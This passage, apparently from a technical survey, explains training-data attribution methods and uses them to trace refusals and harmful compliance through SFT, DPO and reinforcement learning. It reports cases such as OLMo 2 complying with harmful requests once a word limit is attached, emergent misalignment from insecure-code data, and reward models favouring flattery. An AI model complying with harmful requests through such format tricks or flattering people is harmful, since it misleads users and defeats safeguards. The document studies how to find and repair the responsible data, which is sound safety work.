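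The main test of TracIn looked for planted labelling errors. The researchers gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of small photographs, trained a classifier, and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. Mislabelled images should rank high because the other images do little to help the classifier learn their wrong labels. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the errors, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Scores from an early checkpoint identified more of the mislabelled deer and frogs, while scores from a later one identified more of the mislabelled trucks. The test shows that TracIn can find unusual examples and that different checkpoints hold different information, but not that a score predicts what would happen if a developer removed the example.

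For preference pairs, adding up weights across checkpoints partly corrects the fading described in the previous section. In that example, one mislabelled pair outweighed each of 55 correct pairs by 55 to 1 once the margin had reached 40. Adding the weights at margins of 0, 20 and 40, with nothing else changed, gives 2.36 for the mislabelled pair and 0.64 for each correct one, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The 55 correct pairs together contribute 35, so their role in producing the refusals is now visible in the ranking.

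### What later steps do to an effect

TracIn records an effect when it happens and does not update it afterwards. The one-weight model shows why this matters. This time the measure is refusal strength itself, and the model again takes three steps on A, each halving the remaining distance to 1.

| Step on A | TracIn score for the step | Fall in final strength if training skips the step |
|---|---|---|
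| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The first step's TracIn score is four times the third's, but skipping either step has the same effect on the finished model, because the later steps make up most of what a missed first step would have added. The TracIn scores divide the whole rise in refusal strength, 0.875, among the steps. The other column predicts the effect of deleting each step, and its entries add up to only 0.375 because the steps can partly replace one another.

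Later training can also amplify an example's effect. In the earlier example of a weight raised by 0.05, curvature shrank the difference to 0.017 over ten steps. If the curvature were negative and the difference grew by 10% at each step, it would reach 0.13. TracIn would give the example the same score in both cases.

### Data value embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen if training left an example out at one particular step and kept every later batch the same. Their method gives each use of an example a vector, the data value embedding:

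e = (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{t+1}H_{t+1}) ηₜ ∇ℓ(z, wₜ)

The rightmost part is the change that z made to the weights at step t. Each bracket carries that change through one later step. H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch, and I is the identity matrix. The influence on a query is the dot product of e with the query's gradient at the finished model. In the one-weight model, every bracket is 0.5, so the method gives the correct value of 0.125 for each step.

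Multiplying millions of huge matrices is infeasible, so the researchers replace each H with a Gauss-Newton approximation built from the gradients of the examples in the batch, then work backwards from the last step. The influence of an example in the final batch is just its own push. The influence of an example in an earlier batch is its push minus a correction for every later example with a similar gradient. An early refusal about forged doctor's notes therefore keeps most of its influence if nothing like it appears again, but loses most of it if hundreds of similar refusals follow. The approximation has no negative curvature, so with ordinary learning rates it can represent an effect that fades but not one that grows.

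The method requires recording a compressed gradient for every example each time the model trains on it, along with the data order and learning rates. For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, a large public text collection, the finished embeddings took up 171 gigabytes. Computing them ran at 668 examples per second on one processor, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions. The method is faster because the gradients were already recorded during training, while LoGRA has to compute them at the final checkpoint. Queries can be chosen after the embeddings are computed, and each one needs only dot products.

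To test accuracy, Wang, Song and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with plain gradient descent for three passes over the data, then retrained it with individual examples removed from either the last pass or all three, keeping the batch order the same. The embeddings correlated strongly with the actual changes in both cases. Influence functions correlated very weakly, and they gave the same scores in both cases because they cannot account for when an example appeared. This is direct evidence for the method, but only for a tiny model and an optimiser that language-model developers seldom use.

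The researchers then used the embeddings to compare different periods of the Pythia-410M run. Training examples' average influence on the final model was very high briefly at the start, low through a long middle period, and rose gradually towards the end. They attribute the early peak to large gradients at the start, and the low middle period to later data that covered much the same material. As a check, they trained the model with a procedure that picks batches whose gradients match those of a validation set. Using it only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked about as well as using it throughout. Using it only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the gain.

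They divided each batch's influence by its learning rate to make the comparison fair. In a run like OLMo 3's pretraining, where the learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak, the last batches would have only a tenth of the influence that such a curve suggests. They also measured influence on text prediction in general. A habit of refusing might depend on different periods of training, especially if most examples of refusal appear in one stage.

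An experiment with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, shows that a passage's rank can depend on when it appeared in training. The query was a copy of a training passage about a military video game, so that passage should have ranked first. After the first pass over the data, a passage about the history of war ranked above it, because the video game passage had appeared in the low-influence period. After the second and third passes, the video game passage ranked first.

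### SOURCE

Recording a gradient for every example at every step isn't always possible. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proposes SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature, gradients and learning rate as constant within each. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes SOURCE as an approximation to differentiating through the entire run that takes much less computation.

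In a segment of K steps with learning rate η, consider one direction in weight space with curvature σ. Two formulas describe what happens there:

share of an earlier effect that survives the segment = exp(−ηKσ)

build-up from an example within the segment = (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ

The build-up multiplies the example's average gradient, divided by the number of examples. The table uses a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps.

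| Curvature σ | Share of earlier effect that survives | Build-up | Undamped influence function (1/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 9.5 | 100 |

In steep directions, training during the segment erases almost all earlier effects, and SOURCE matches the influence function. In flat directions, earlier effects survive, and the influence function greatly overstates an example's effect because it is calculated as if training had continued until the weights settled. With a single segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with a damping of 1/(ηK), here 0.1, a value researchers otherwise have to choose by hand.

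When a model trains on one dataset and then another, the method scores an example from the first dataset by multiplying the effect it built up in the first segment of training by the share of that effect that survives the second. The method needs a few checkpoints per segment, the learning rates and the number of steps, but not the data order. It takes the compute of an EK-FAC influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. A variant that averages the weights within each segment multiplies the EK-FAC compute only by the number of segments.

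Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million weights, usually with six checkpoints and three segments. They drew 100 random subsets of the training data, retrained on each several times, and checked how well the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the order of the outcomes. When each method used a single training run, SOURCE gave the best predictions on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks. When they averaged scores over ten runs, it was best on all but one. Every method did much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example.

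Two other tests more closely resemble the problem of tracing safety behaviour. In models stopped after only three passes over noisy data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. In image classifiers trained on one kind of picture and then another, SOURCE also did well at tracing the final model's behaviour back to the first stage. Those classifiers kept the same kind of loss throughout, whereas the loss changes when a model moves from SFT to DPO. SOURCE also averages over each segment of training, so the effects of an example that helps in the first half of a segment and harms in the second can cancel unless the researcher divides the segment further.

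### Shapley values, with three examples

A developer who wants to divide credit for a behaviour among training examples, rather than predict the effect of deleting them, can use the Shapley value from game theory. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the measure of that behaviour when the example is added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time.

Suppose training examples A and B are near-identical refusals, and in example C the assistant complies with a borderline request. A model trained on none of them refuses 20% of harmful requests. Training on A, B or both raises that rate to 90%, while training on C alone lowers it to 10%. The rate is 60% with C and either A or B, and 85% with all three.

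| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70 | 0 | −5 |
| A, C, B | 70 | 25 | −30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 70 | −5 |
| B, C, A | 25 | 70 | −30 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 25 | −10 |
| C, B, A | 25 | 50 | −10 |
| Average | 40 | 40 | −15 |

The averages add up to 65, the full rise from 20% to 85%. Leave-one-out gives A and B 25 points each and C −5, which leaves 20 points unexplained. The Shapley value is the only rule that always divides up the whole change, gives interchangeable examples equal values, gives zero to an example that never changes the result, and lets researchers add values across queries. But it averages over datasets that nobody intends to use. If a developer deletes A, the refusal rate will fall by 25 points, not 40.

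Three examples require eight training runs, and each additional example doubles that number. The results also describe the training procedure on average rather than the model that one run produced.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, apply the idea to single steps. At each step, they ask how the query's loss would have changed if only some of the batch had contributed to the update, calculate each example's Shapley value for that small change, and add up the values over the run. If they approximate the change in loss with gradients alone, an example's value is the same as its TracIn score over all steps. A more accurate version includes the curvature of the query's loss, H:

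value at one step = η ∇ℓ(q) · ∇ℓ(z) − (η²/2) ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H G

G is the sum of the gradients of all the examples in the batch. In the one-weight model, the correction brings A's score down from 0.219 to the true 0.055. It also reduces the value of near-copies in the same batch, which then share the credit. Copies in different batches don't share credit this way, because every step starts from the weights that the full dataset produced. Like TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley therefore leaves out what later training does to an effect.

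The method is fast because training already computes each layer's inputs and error signals, which are enough to calculate the dot product of two gradients without forming either gradient. The gradient-only version took about as long as ordinary training, and the version with curvature took about twice as long. But the developer must choose the query before training starts. For a later query, the developer can use saved checkpoints to approximate the scores.

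Wang, Mittal and colleagues trained the small version of GPT-2 on the Pile and tracked how much each kind of text helped it predict a mathematical passage. General web pages helped for the first few steps, soon hurt, and then had almost no effect. Scientific papers contributed the most, far beyond their share of the data. The researchers argue that general text teaches basic grammar and common knowledge, and that learning these helps with specialised text only early in training.

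About 16% of the texts in a 10-billion-token sample had negative values for general prediction. A model retrained without them reached a chosen test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result supports the ranking as a whole, but it can't confirm the value of any single text. Some texts may have scored badly only because they differed from the validation set.

### The optimiser changes the score

The formulas above describe plain gradient descent. Adam instead divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which can reverse a score. Suppose an example's gradient is 1 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and the query's gradients for the same weights are 0.1 and −1. The plain dot product is 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the example looks helpful. If the example's gradients are typical in size for their weights, then Adam, ignoring momentum, takes an equally large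 step in both, and the product becomes 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that scores assuming plain gradient descent had correlations between 0.11 and 0.84 with Adam-based values, depending on the test. A version that included Adam's running averages had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual effect of single Adam steps, and training GPT-2 with it ran at about 95% of the normal speed. They also tested both versions by searching about 1,000 texts for the source of a query. When the query shared only a topic with its source, the source ranked 69th on average with the Adam version and 233rd with the plain one.

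The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring 10% of a set of film-review sentences. Accuracy after retraining was 88.8%, compared with 87.0% when they removed a random 10%, which supports the Adam scores. Their comparison with plain scores is less informative, because they trained those models with plain gradient descent and so did not test plain scores on a model trained with Adam. The method treats Adam's running averages as fixed, which leaves out an example's effect on the size of later steps.

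### When the model helps produce its own data

All these methods assume that the later data would have been the same without the example. That is true of a fixed SFT dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers it trains on, so removing one answer changes the answers that follow. The assumption also fails if a developer collects new preference pairs from the current model's responses, or samples the DPO responses from the SFT checkpoint, in which case removing an SFT example would change the preference data.

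Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions that coincide for fixed data. Replay keeps the recorded later data and asks how the changed model would have learned from it. Intervention lets the changed model produce new data. The difference between them comes from the futures that become more or less likely:

effect of intervention = average effect of replay + Σ (change in a future's probability × outcome in that future)

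This holds for small changes in an example's weight. A larger change shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose that two futures are equally likely after some training step. In one, the model happens to write some clear refusals, earns a reward for them and ends with a refusal rate of 90%. In the other, it ends at 50%. Skipping the step would raise the final rate by 2 percentage points in either future, so replay gives an effect of +2. But skipping it would also lower the probability of the first future to 30%. The expected rate would fall from 70% to 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 52 = 64%, so the real effect is −6 percentage points.

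Rege proves that such a reversal can occur even in a two-round problem where the learner chooses between two options. A further proof shows that better replay can't solve this in general, because two environments can have the same probability for every future and the same learner response to each, yet differ in how the data would change if the learner changed.

An exception is when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the probabilities of those choices are known. A researcher can then reweight the recorded futures by how likely the changed model would have been to produce them. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning roughly meets these conditions because its prompts are fixed and a program checks the answers, but collecting preferences from live users breaks the first condition, since people may ask different questions, or stop asking, depending on how the model treats them.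 Even when both conditions hold, the weights can become unmanageable. If 100 answers each become 10% more likely, the weight on that sequence of answers grows by a factor of nearly 14,000.

Replay can also be good enough. The gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that no choice has a probability close to zero or one. Language models often don't meet that condition, because they give many tokens such probabilities.

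*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by measuring influence only within single rounds of PPO. In each round, the model collects a batch of experience and then trains on it, so the data stay fixed while it trains. The paper applies TracIn within a round to measure influence on either the log-probability of a particular action, which for a language model could be a refusal, or a stand-in for the expected reward.

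In six simulated tasks, including driving and walking, the most harmful records tended to be those where the algorithm had misjudged how good an action was. Filtering out harmful records in every round let the model match ordinary PPO's best results in 20–67% fewer rounds. Removing records at random made training worse, so the gain did not come from using less data. Removing every record with a negative score often discarded too many records.

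Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, to write less toxic text. Their filter removed about half of the answers, and the model needed less than half as many rounds to surpass ordinary training. Total running time fell to about a quarter. This is good evidence that scores within a round can improve training, but weaker evidence about causes, because the scores don't account for later rounds and the researchers say the scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning. The reward-based measure also takes the reward as given, so if a reward model gives high scores to flattery, flattering answers will count as helpful.

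Rege describes a newer method, by Liu and colleagues (2026), that follows effects over a longer window of several rounds. It is still a form of replay because it keeps the recorded answers fixed.

### What to save for SFT followed by DPO

Before training starts, a developer who plans to trace refusals through SFT and DPO has to decide what to record. The table compares the options.

| Method | Records needed | Main cost | What it leaves out |
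|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | Checkpoints, learning rates | Gradients for all examples at each checkpoint | Later fading or growth |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for each use of an example, data order, learning rates | Storage | Effects that grow, Adam's rescaling |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints, learning rates, step counts | EK-FAC and gradients at each checkpoint | Timing within a segment |
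| In-Run Data Shapley | The query, before training | Up to twice the training time | Later fading or growth |
| Scores within PPO rounds | Each round's answers and starting weights | Small | Later rounds |

The data order takes the least storage of any record and is the hardest to reconstruct. Tülu 3's SFT stage passed twice over 939,344 examples, and a list of which example appeared at which step would take less than 10 megabytes. Checkpoints are much larger. A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and Adam's two running averages add 64 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Five full checkpoints per stage would take 800 gigabytes, which most groups that can train such a model can afford to store.

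The checkpoints should include the model's parameters at the start of DPO, when every pair still has a weight of 0.5, and several sets from early in the stage, when the pair weights change fastest. Saving each response's log-probability under the frozen model also helps. If the finished SFT model is an average of several runs, as in OLMo 3 Think, the developer needs records from all of them, because an example's effect on the averaged parameters is the average of its effects in the separate runs, weighted the same way.

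TracInCP with Adam's rescaling is a reasonable first choice for ranking preference pairs by their effect on refusals, since it is simple and credits pairs that the model learned early. SOURCE suits SFT examples better, because it estimates how much of their effect survived DPO. But it needs an adjustment for this pipeline, because removing an SFT example also changes the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison. Suppose the example had raised the log-probability of a refusal relative to a compliant answer by 2. Both the trained model and the frozen copy start DPO with that difference, so it cancels in the loss, and DPO creates little pressure to remove it. A calculation that keeps the frozen copy unchanged will exaggerate how much of the SFT effect DPO erases.

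Outsiders often have only the final weights and the data. They can still compute an influence function, and can use SOURCE's formula to estimate a damping value if the developer has published the learning rate and the number of steps. If the SFT checkpoint is also public, as it is for Tülu 3, they can measure each pair's margin at the end of DPO and average the scores from the start and end of the stage. If they have enough compute, they can do better by repeating the DPO stage from that checkpoint and recording everything. The scores will be for the new run, so the researchers should first check that the new model refuses about as often as the released one, and on the same prompts.

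A researcher without the training data can only score candidate texts. Garima and colleagues point out that TracInCP can estimate how an example would have affected the model if it had been in the training set. Such a score may suggest what kind of data produced a refusal, but it can't show that the developer used that data.

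## Tracing harmful compliance with activations and AI judges

Most of the methods described so far require a gradient for every training example, often at several checkpoints. Another approach, which takes less compute, is to run each example through the model and record its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text. A model with 7 or 8 billion weights has about 4,000 activations per token at each layer. Many traits, including refusal, correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these activations, and a text whose activations lie far along that direction probably shows the trait. Researchers call such a direction a probe.

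### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this idea to training data in 2025 with persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. It generates one group of responses that show the trait and another that do not. The persona vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations.

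To score a training example, the method compares the response in the dataset with the response that the model would have written before fine-tuning:

projection difference = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)]

Here v is the persona vector and a(·) is a response's activations. Suppose v represents flattery. One training response has a projection of 5 on v and the model's own answer to that prompt has 4.5, so the example scores 0.5. Another training response has a projection of 3 and the model's own answer has 0, so that example scores 3. The second example ranks higher, even though its text is less flattering, because the model has more to learn from it.

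### From influence functions to probes

In *Concept Influence*, Matthew Kowal and colleagues combine persona vectors with influence functions. An ordinary influence function estimates how a training example z changes the likelihood of one particular response. Their version estimates how z changes the strength of a concept in the model's activations on a test text q:

influence of z on the concept = −∇[v · a(q)]ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

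The test texts are the responses in which the fine-tuned model shows the trait most strongly. The rest of the calculation is the same as before, including the EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian H.

The cheap methods follow from this formula if one simplifies it in four steps:

1. Replace H with the identity matrix, which ignores curvature, as gradient similarity does.
2. Split each gradient into two parts, the gradient with respect to the activations and a matrix that relates activations to weights. The score becomes −vᵀM∇ₐℓ(z). The matrix M describes how a change in the weights that shifts the activations on z also shifts them on q. Replace M with the identity too.
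3. What remains, −v · ∇ₐℓ(z), measures how far the activations would move along v if they moved so as to lower the loss on z. Replace that movement with the difference between the training response's activations and those of the model's own response. This gives the projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own response. The score is then v · a(training response), which Kowal's team call Vector Filter.

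The second step assumes that what the model learns from a training text carries over unchanged to the test text, which is least likely when the texts have little in common. The third step is more a plausible substitution than a strict approximation.

| Method | Computation for each training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | Activations of the training response | 57 |
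| Projection difference | The same, plus the model's own response | 142 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient | 1,170 |
| Influence function | Gradient | 1,161 |

The times for the last two methods leave out the work of estimating the inverse Hessian.

Kowal and colleagues tested all four methods on datasets that can cause emergent misalignment. Half of each dataset was good responses, and the other half was extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, depending on the dataset. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset, ranked the examples, retrained without the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and had a judge model rate how "evil" the new model's answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. A small part of the data sometimes accounted for most of the effect. Training on all the insecure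 code produced a score of about 1, while training on only the examples ranked most influential produced about 10.

The methods that need less compute did better than ordinary influence functions on the opinions and the medical advice, which resemble the questions used to test for evil. On the mathematics data, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely. The activations for a wrong sum have little in common with those for an evil answer, even if training on many wrong sums makes a model worse in other ways. The sycophancy results illustrate why subtracting the model's own response can help. Qwen already gave some sycophantic answers before fine-tuning, and the projection difference was the best method on the opinions and medical data, perhaps because it picked out examples that would increase the trait.

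The team also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and annotated by volunteers. About 2–3% of the conversations are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that Vector Filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, therefore worked best on real data. However, the evil scores all fall within two points of each other on a 100-point scale, and some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

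### How OLMo 2 lost a safeguard

The most detailed case from real preference data concerns OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri describe it in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. After SFT, the 7B version of OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it often complied if the request came with an innocuous instruction about form, such as a word limit. For one request to write something dishonest, the SFT checkpoint refused every time. The DPO checkpoint also refused the plain request every time, but complied in 95% of responses when the request included a word limit. The effect was even stronger in the 32B version.

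Nobody planted this behaviour, so it is a more realistic test for attribution than a poisoned dataset. To measure it, the researchers took 120 prompts of this kind from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated 100 responses to each. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether the responses were harmful. All 120 prompts share a rather specific format, but harmful responses to a separate set of more natural prompts also rose sharply after DPO.

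To find the preference pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri built a probe for the change between the two checkpoints:

1. Grok 4, a model from xAI, wrote 8,000 harmful requests in 20 categories. The researchers attached one to three instructions about form to each request.
2. Both checkpoints answered each request 100 times with the instructions and 100 times without them, and GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of every answer. The researchers kept the 150 requests that produced a toxic answer only from the DPO checkpoint and only with the instructions.
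3. For each of the 150, they ran the SFT checkpoint's refusal and the DPO checkpoint's compliant answer through the SFT checkpoint and averaged each answer's activations over its tokens. The compliant answer's activations minus the refusal's give the behaviour vector. The average of the 150 behaviour vectors is the probe.
4. They ran the two responses of every preference pair through the SFT checkpoint in the same way. The chosen response's activations minus the rejected response's give the pair vector.
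5. They ranked all 378,000 pairs by the cosine similarity between pair vector and probe.

To see how the ranking works, suppose there are only two activations, one tracking compliance and the other length, and the probe is (3, 1). In one pair, the chosen response complies and the rejected one refuses, which gives a pair vector of (2, 1) and a similarity to the probe of 0.99. Swapping the labels makes the similarity −0.99. In another pair, both responses comply and the chosen one is longer, which gives a vector of (0, 2). Its similarity is 0.32, even though a model would learn nothing about refusing from this pair. The probe includes some length because compliant answers tend to be longer than refusals. A behaviour vector captures every difference between the two answers, including those the researcher doesn't care about.

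Xiao and Aranguri checked that the probe affects the behaviour by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations at layer 20 while it generated text. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that included an instruction about form, but its responses to the plain requests hardly changed.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied and the rejected one refused. Most of the prompts asked for crude, sexual or mocking creative writing, often with detailed instructions about tone and content. The five lowest-ranked pairs showed the opposite pattern, and not all of their prompts were harmful. One asked for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The probe evidently separates complying from refusing better than it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

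Such pairs probably entered the dataset because of how Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) built it. As with Tülu 3, several models answered each prompt, here drawn from a pool of 20 models, and GPT-4o's grades determined which answer became the chosen response. If GPT-4o again did not rate safety, an answer that followed detailed instructions would usually score higher than a refusal.

### Removing, swapping and dropping sources

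To test the ranking, the researchers changed the preference data, repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint, and compared the result with a rerun on the original data.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, slightly worse mathematics |
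| Drop every pair with a response from four source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following. Xiao and Aranguri also say it did not worsen over-refusal, but their detailed results show a slight increase. An increase is expected if the probe mainly measures willingness to comply, because the filter then removes pairs that teach compliance and keeps those that teach refusal, including refusals of harmless requests.

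They take the stronger effect of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs are mislabelled. The examples at the top of the ranking support this, but comparing swapping with removal provides little evidence about the labels. Swapping a pair changes the update more than removing it does, so it would probably reduce compliance more even if every label were correct.

For the third change, the researchers calculated what percentage of each source model's chosen responses appeared in the top 3,000 pairs. They then dropped every pair with a chosen or rejected response from any of the four models with the highest percentages. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the dataset. The top 30,000 pairs make up only 8%, so the 84% and the 63% are not directly comparable. Each ranking method also produced a different set of four models. The most effective set came from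 a variant of the probe that compares a pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors separately and keeps the highest similarity. Averaging the vectors may have hidden pairs that closely matched only a few kinds of request.

The retrained models were also less likely to comply when the requests came with other types of formatting instruction, or with two at once. That check used only ten prompts.

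### Asking an AI judge instead

A more obvious way to find harmful pairs is to have a language model read them. Xiao and Aranguri had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of each response from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the chosen response's rating minus the rejected one's. A pair with ratings of 80 and 5 scores 75, and a pair with two harmless responses scores 0. They also tried having the judge consider how well each response followed the prompt's instructions, since those instructions trigger the behaviour, but this brought no significant improvement. The third method they compared was LESS, which they adapted to the DPO loss.

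The probe reduced harmful responses the most when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and LESS both did better than the probe at 3,000, the smallest removal. This may be because the pairs the probe ranks highest are so alike. If they are mostly crude fiction, removing them may do little about the other kinds of request in the test. The judge's ranking is close to random after the clear cases, because most pairs in a general preference dataset contain no toxic response and their scores are tied at or near zero. On this evidence, a developer who can remove only a few thousand pairs would do better with the judge.

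The probe took about 12 hours on one H100 processor to rank the full dataset and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the judge cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the probe. The procedure above implies generating 3.2 million answers and rating each for toxicity, while the judge had to rate only about 756,000 responses to rank the whole dataset. At the same price per rating, the 3.2 million ratings would cost about $2,100. LESS also incurs this cost because it used the same 150 requests as its query, but the judge did not need those requests. The probe becomes cheaper per behaviour when a developer investigates many, because the pair vectors do not depend on the behaviour and can be stored.

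The judge also has the advantage of needing no access to the model, but it therefore cannot detect whether the model already behaves as a response suggests, or whether one kind of harmful pair affects this model more than another. All three methods rely on GPT-5-mini, which ranked the pairs for the judge method, selected the requests for the probe and for LESS, and scored the retrained models. Any consistent mistake it makes about what counts as harmful could therefore affect both the rankings and the test used to evaluate them.

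Judges and probes can both fail when a behaviour has no small set of sources. Rosser and Lee found this for many SFT behaviours in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*.

### What a probe from the SFT checkpoint measures

All the activations in the OLMo 2 study come from the checkpoint before DPO. A pair's score therefore estimates which direction the pair would push the model at the start of DPO. It does not reflect when the model trained on the pair or what the model had learned by then.

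An advantage of the probe is that its scores, unlike DPO gradients, do not shrink once the model has learned a pair. In the earlier example of 55 similar refusal pairs and one mislabelled pair, a refusal probe would give all 55 about the same high score and the mislabelled pair an equally low one.

The scores can't distinguish a pair that changed the model from one that came too late to matter. If the model trains on 1,000 nearly identical pairs, the first few may produce most of the change, but the probe will rank the last as high as the first. The probe also can't detect a pair that helps early in training and harms later, because each pair's score has only one sign, which depends on the SFT checkpoint. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the pair vector, so a pair whose responses differ only slightly can rank as high as one whose responses differ greatly.

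Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs measures their joint effect over the whole DPO stage, which is what a developer needs to know to repair the data. To find out when the pairs had their effect, one could leave them out for only part of the DPO run, as Lee and colleagues did with single examples in their toy network, or calculate trajectory scores for the top pairs alone. Xiao and Aranguri did run evaluations every 500 steps on the models trained without data from certain source models. Such measurements can show when harmful compliance appears in a run, but they do not connect it to the pairs in use at that point.

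### Describing a preference dataset before training

Building the OLMo 2 probe required knowing which behaviour to look for and having a model that had already acquired it. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without knowing them in advance. They computed a behaviour vector for each chat prompt in a random sample, compared these with the vectors of randomly sampled preference pairs, and clustered the similarities. In two clusters of prompts, DPO had made the model more compliant with harmful requests. One cluster matched pairs that reward compliance. The other matched pairs whose chosen responses were refusals, which should have taught the model to refuse. The clusters mixed requests with and without formatting instructions, and the researchers do not claim that the technique would have uncovered the specific behaviour on its own.

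In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe a dataset without using the trained model. They convert the two responses in each pair into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each of these differences from a few features, here about 4 out of 32. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to correspond to something a person can name, such as the use of emojis. A language model writes a description of each feature from example pairs, and the researchers keep only descriptions that also fit other pairs.

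The features show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both responses to every harmful prompt are refusals, a model can't learn from the labels whether to refuse. To find the preferences people expressed, Movva's team estimated how each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after adjusting for length. In votes from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered the win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, and the alternative response was often unsafe. In Anthropic's HH data, by contrast, answering a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences about refusal.

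To test whether the description was useful, the team swapped the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model with 3 billion weights. The swap raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and did not significantly change its other scores. Training on the original votes had made the model prefer unsafe answers. The team did not use the reward model to train a language model. *SAFER* (2025) applies a similar method to the internal features of reward models, using 32 safety-related features to decide which pairs to discard or relabel.

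A feature's description can also mislead. In one dataset, responses that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although most annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The annotators probably disliked these responses because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. The method embeds only the responses, so it has to infer from them alone whether a refusal was appropriate.

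### Predicting what DPO will change

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the activations of the model about to undergo DPO, so their description is specific to that model and they can test it as a prediction. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's SFT data for OLMo 3, trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on its activations, and grouped features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. They then analysed about 260,000 preference pairs from Dolci, Ai2's dataset for OLMo 3.

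For each pair and each cluster, they count the features that appear in the chosen response, subtract the number that appear in the rejected response, and divide by the number of features in the cluster. If a refusal cluster has four features, with one in the chosen response and three in the rejected one, the pair scores −0.5. They then subtract the average score over all other pairs from the average within a group of pairs on similar topics. If the group averages −0.3 and the other pairs average 0.1, the result is −0.4, which means that the data discourage refusal more on this topic than elsewhere. The comparison matters because chosen responses tend to be longer and therefore contain more features of almost every kind. They group pairs only by what the two responses contain, not by which was chosen, so the grouping does not determine the result in advance.

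The team compared the predicted changes with the actual changes in the model's responses after DPO. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation between clusters (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which looks for effects on particular kinds of prompt, reached 58%. Many of its groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs, and have correspondingly small effects. Both figures come from responses to prompts in Dolci itself, so they are weaker evidence of how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

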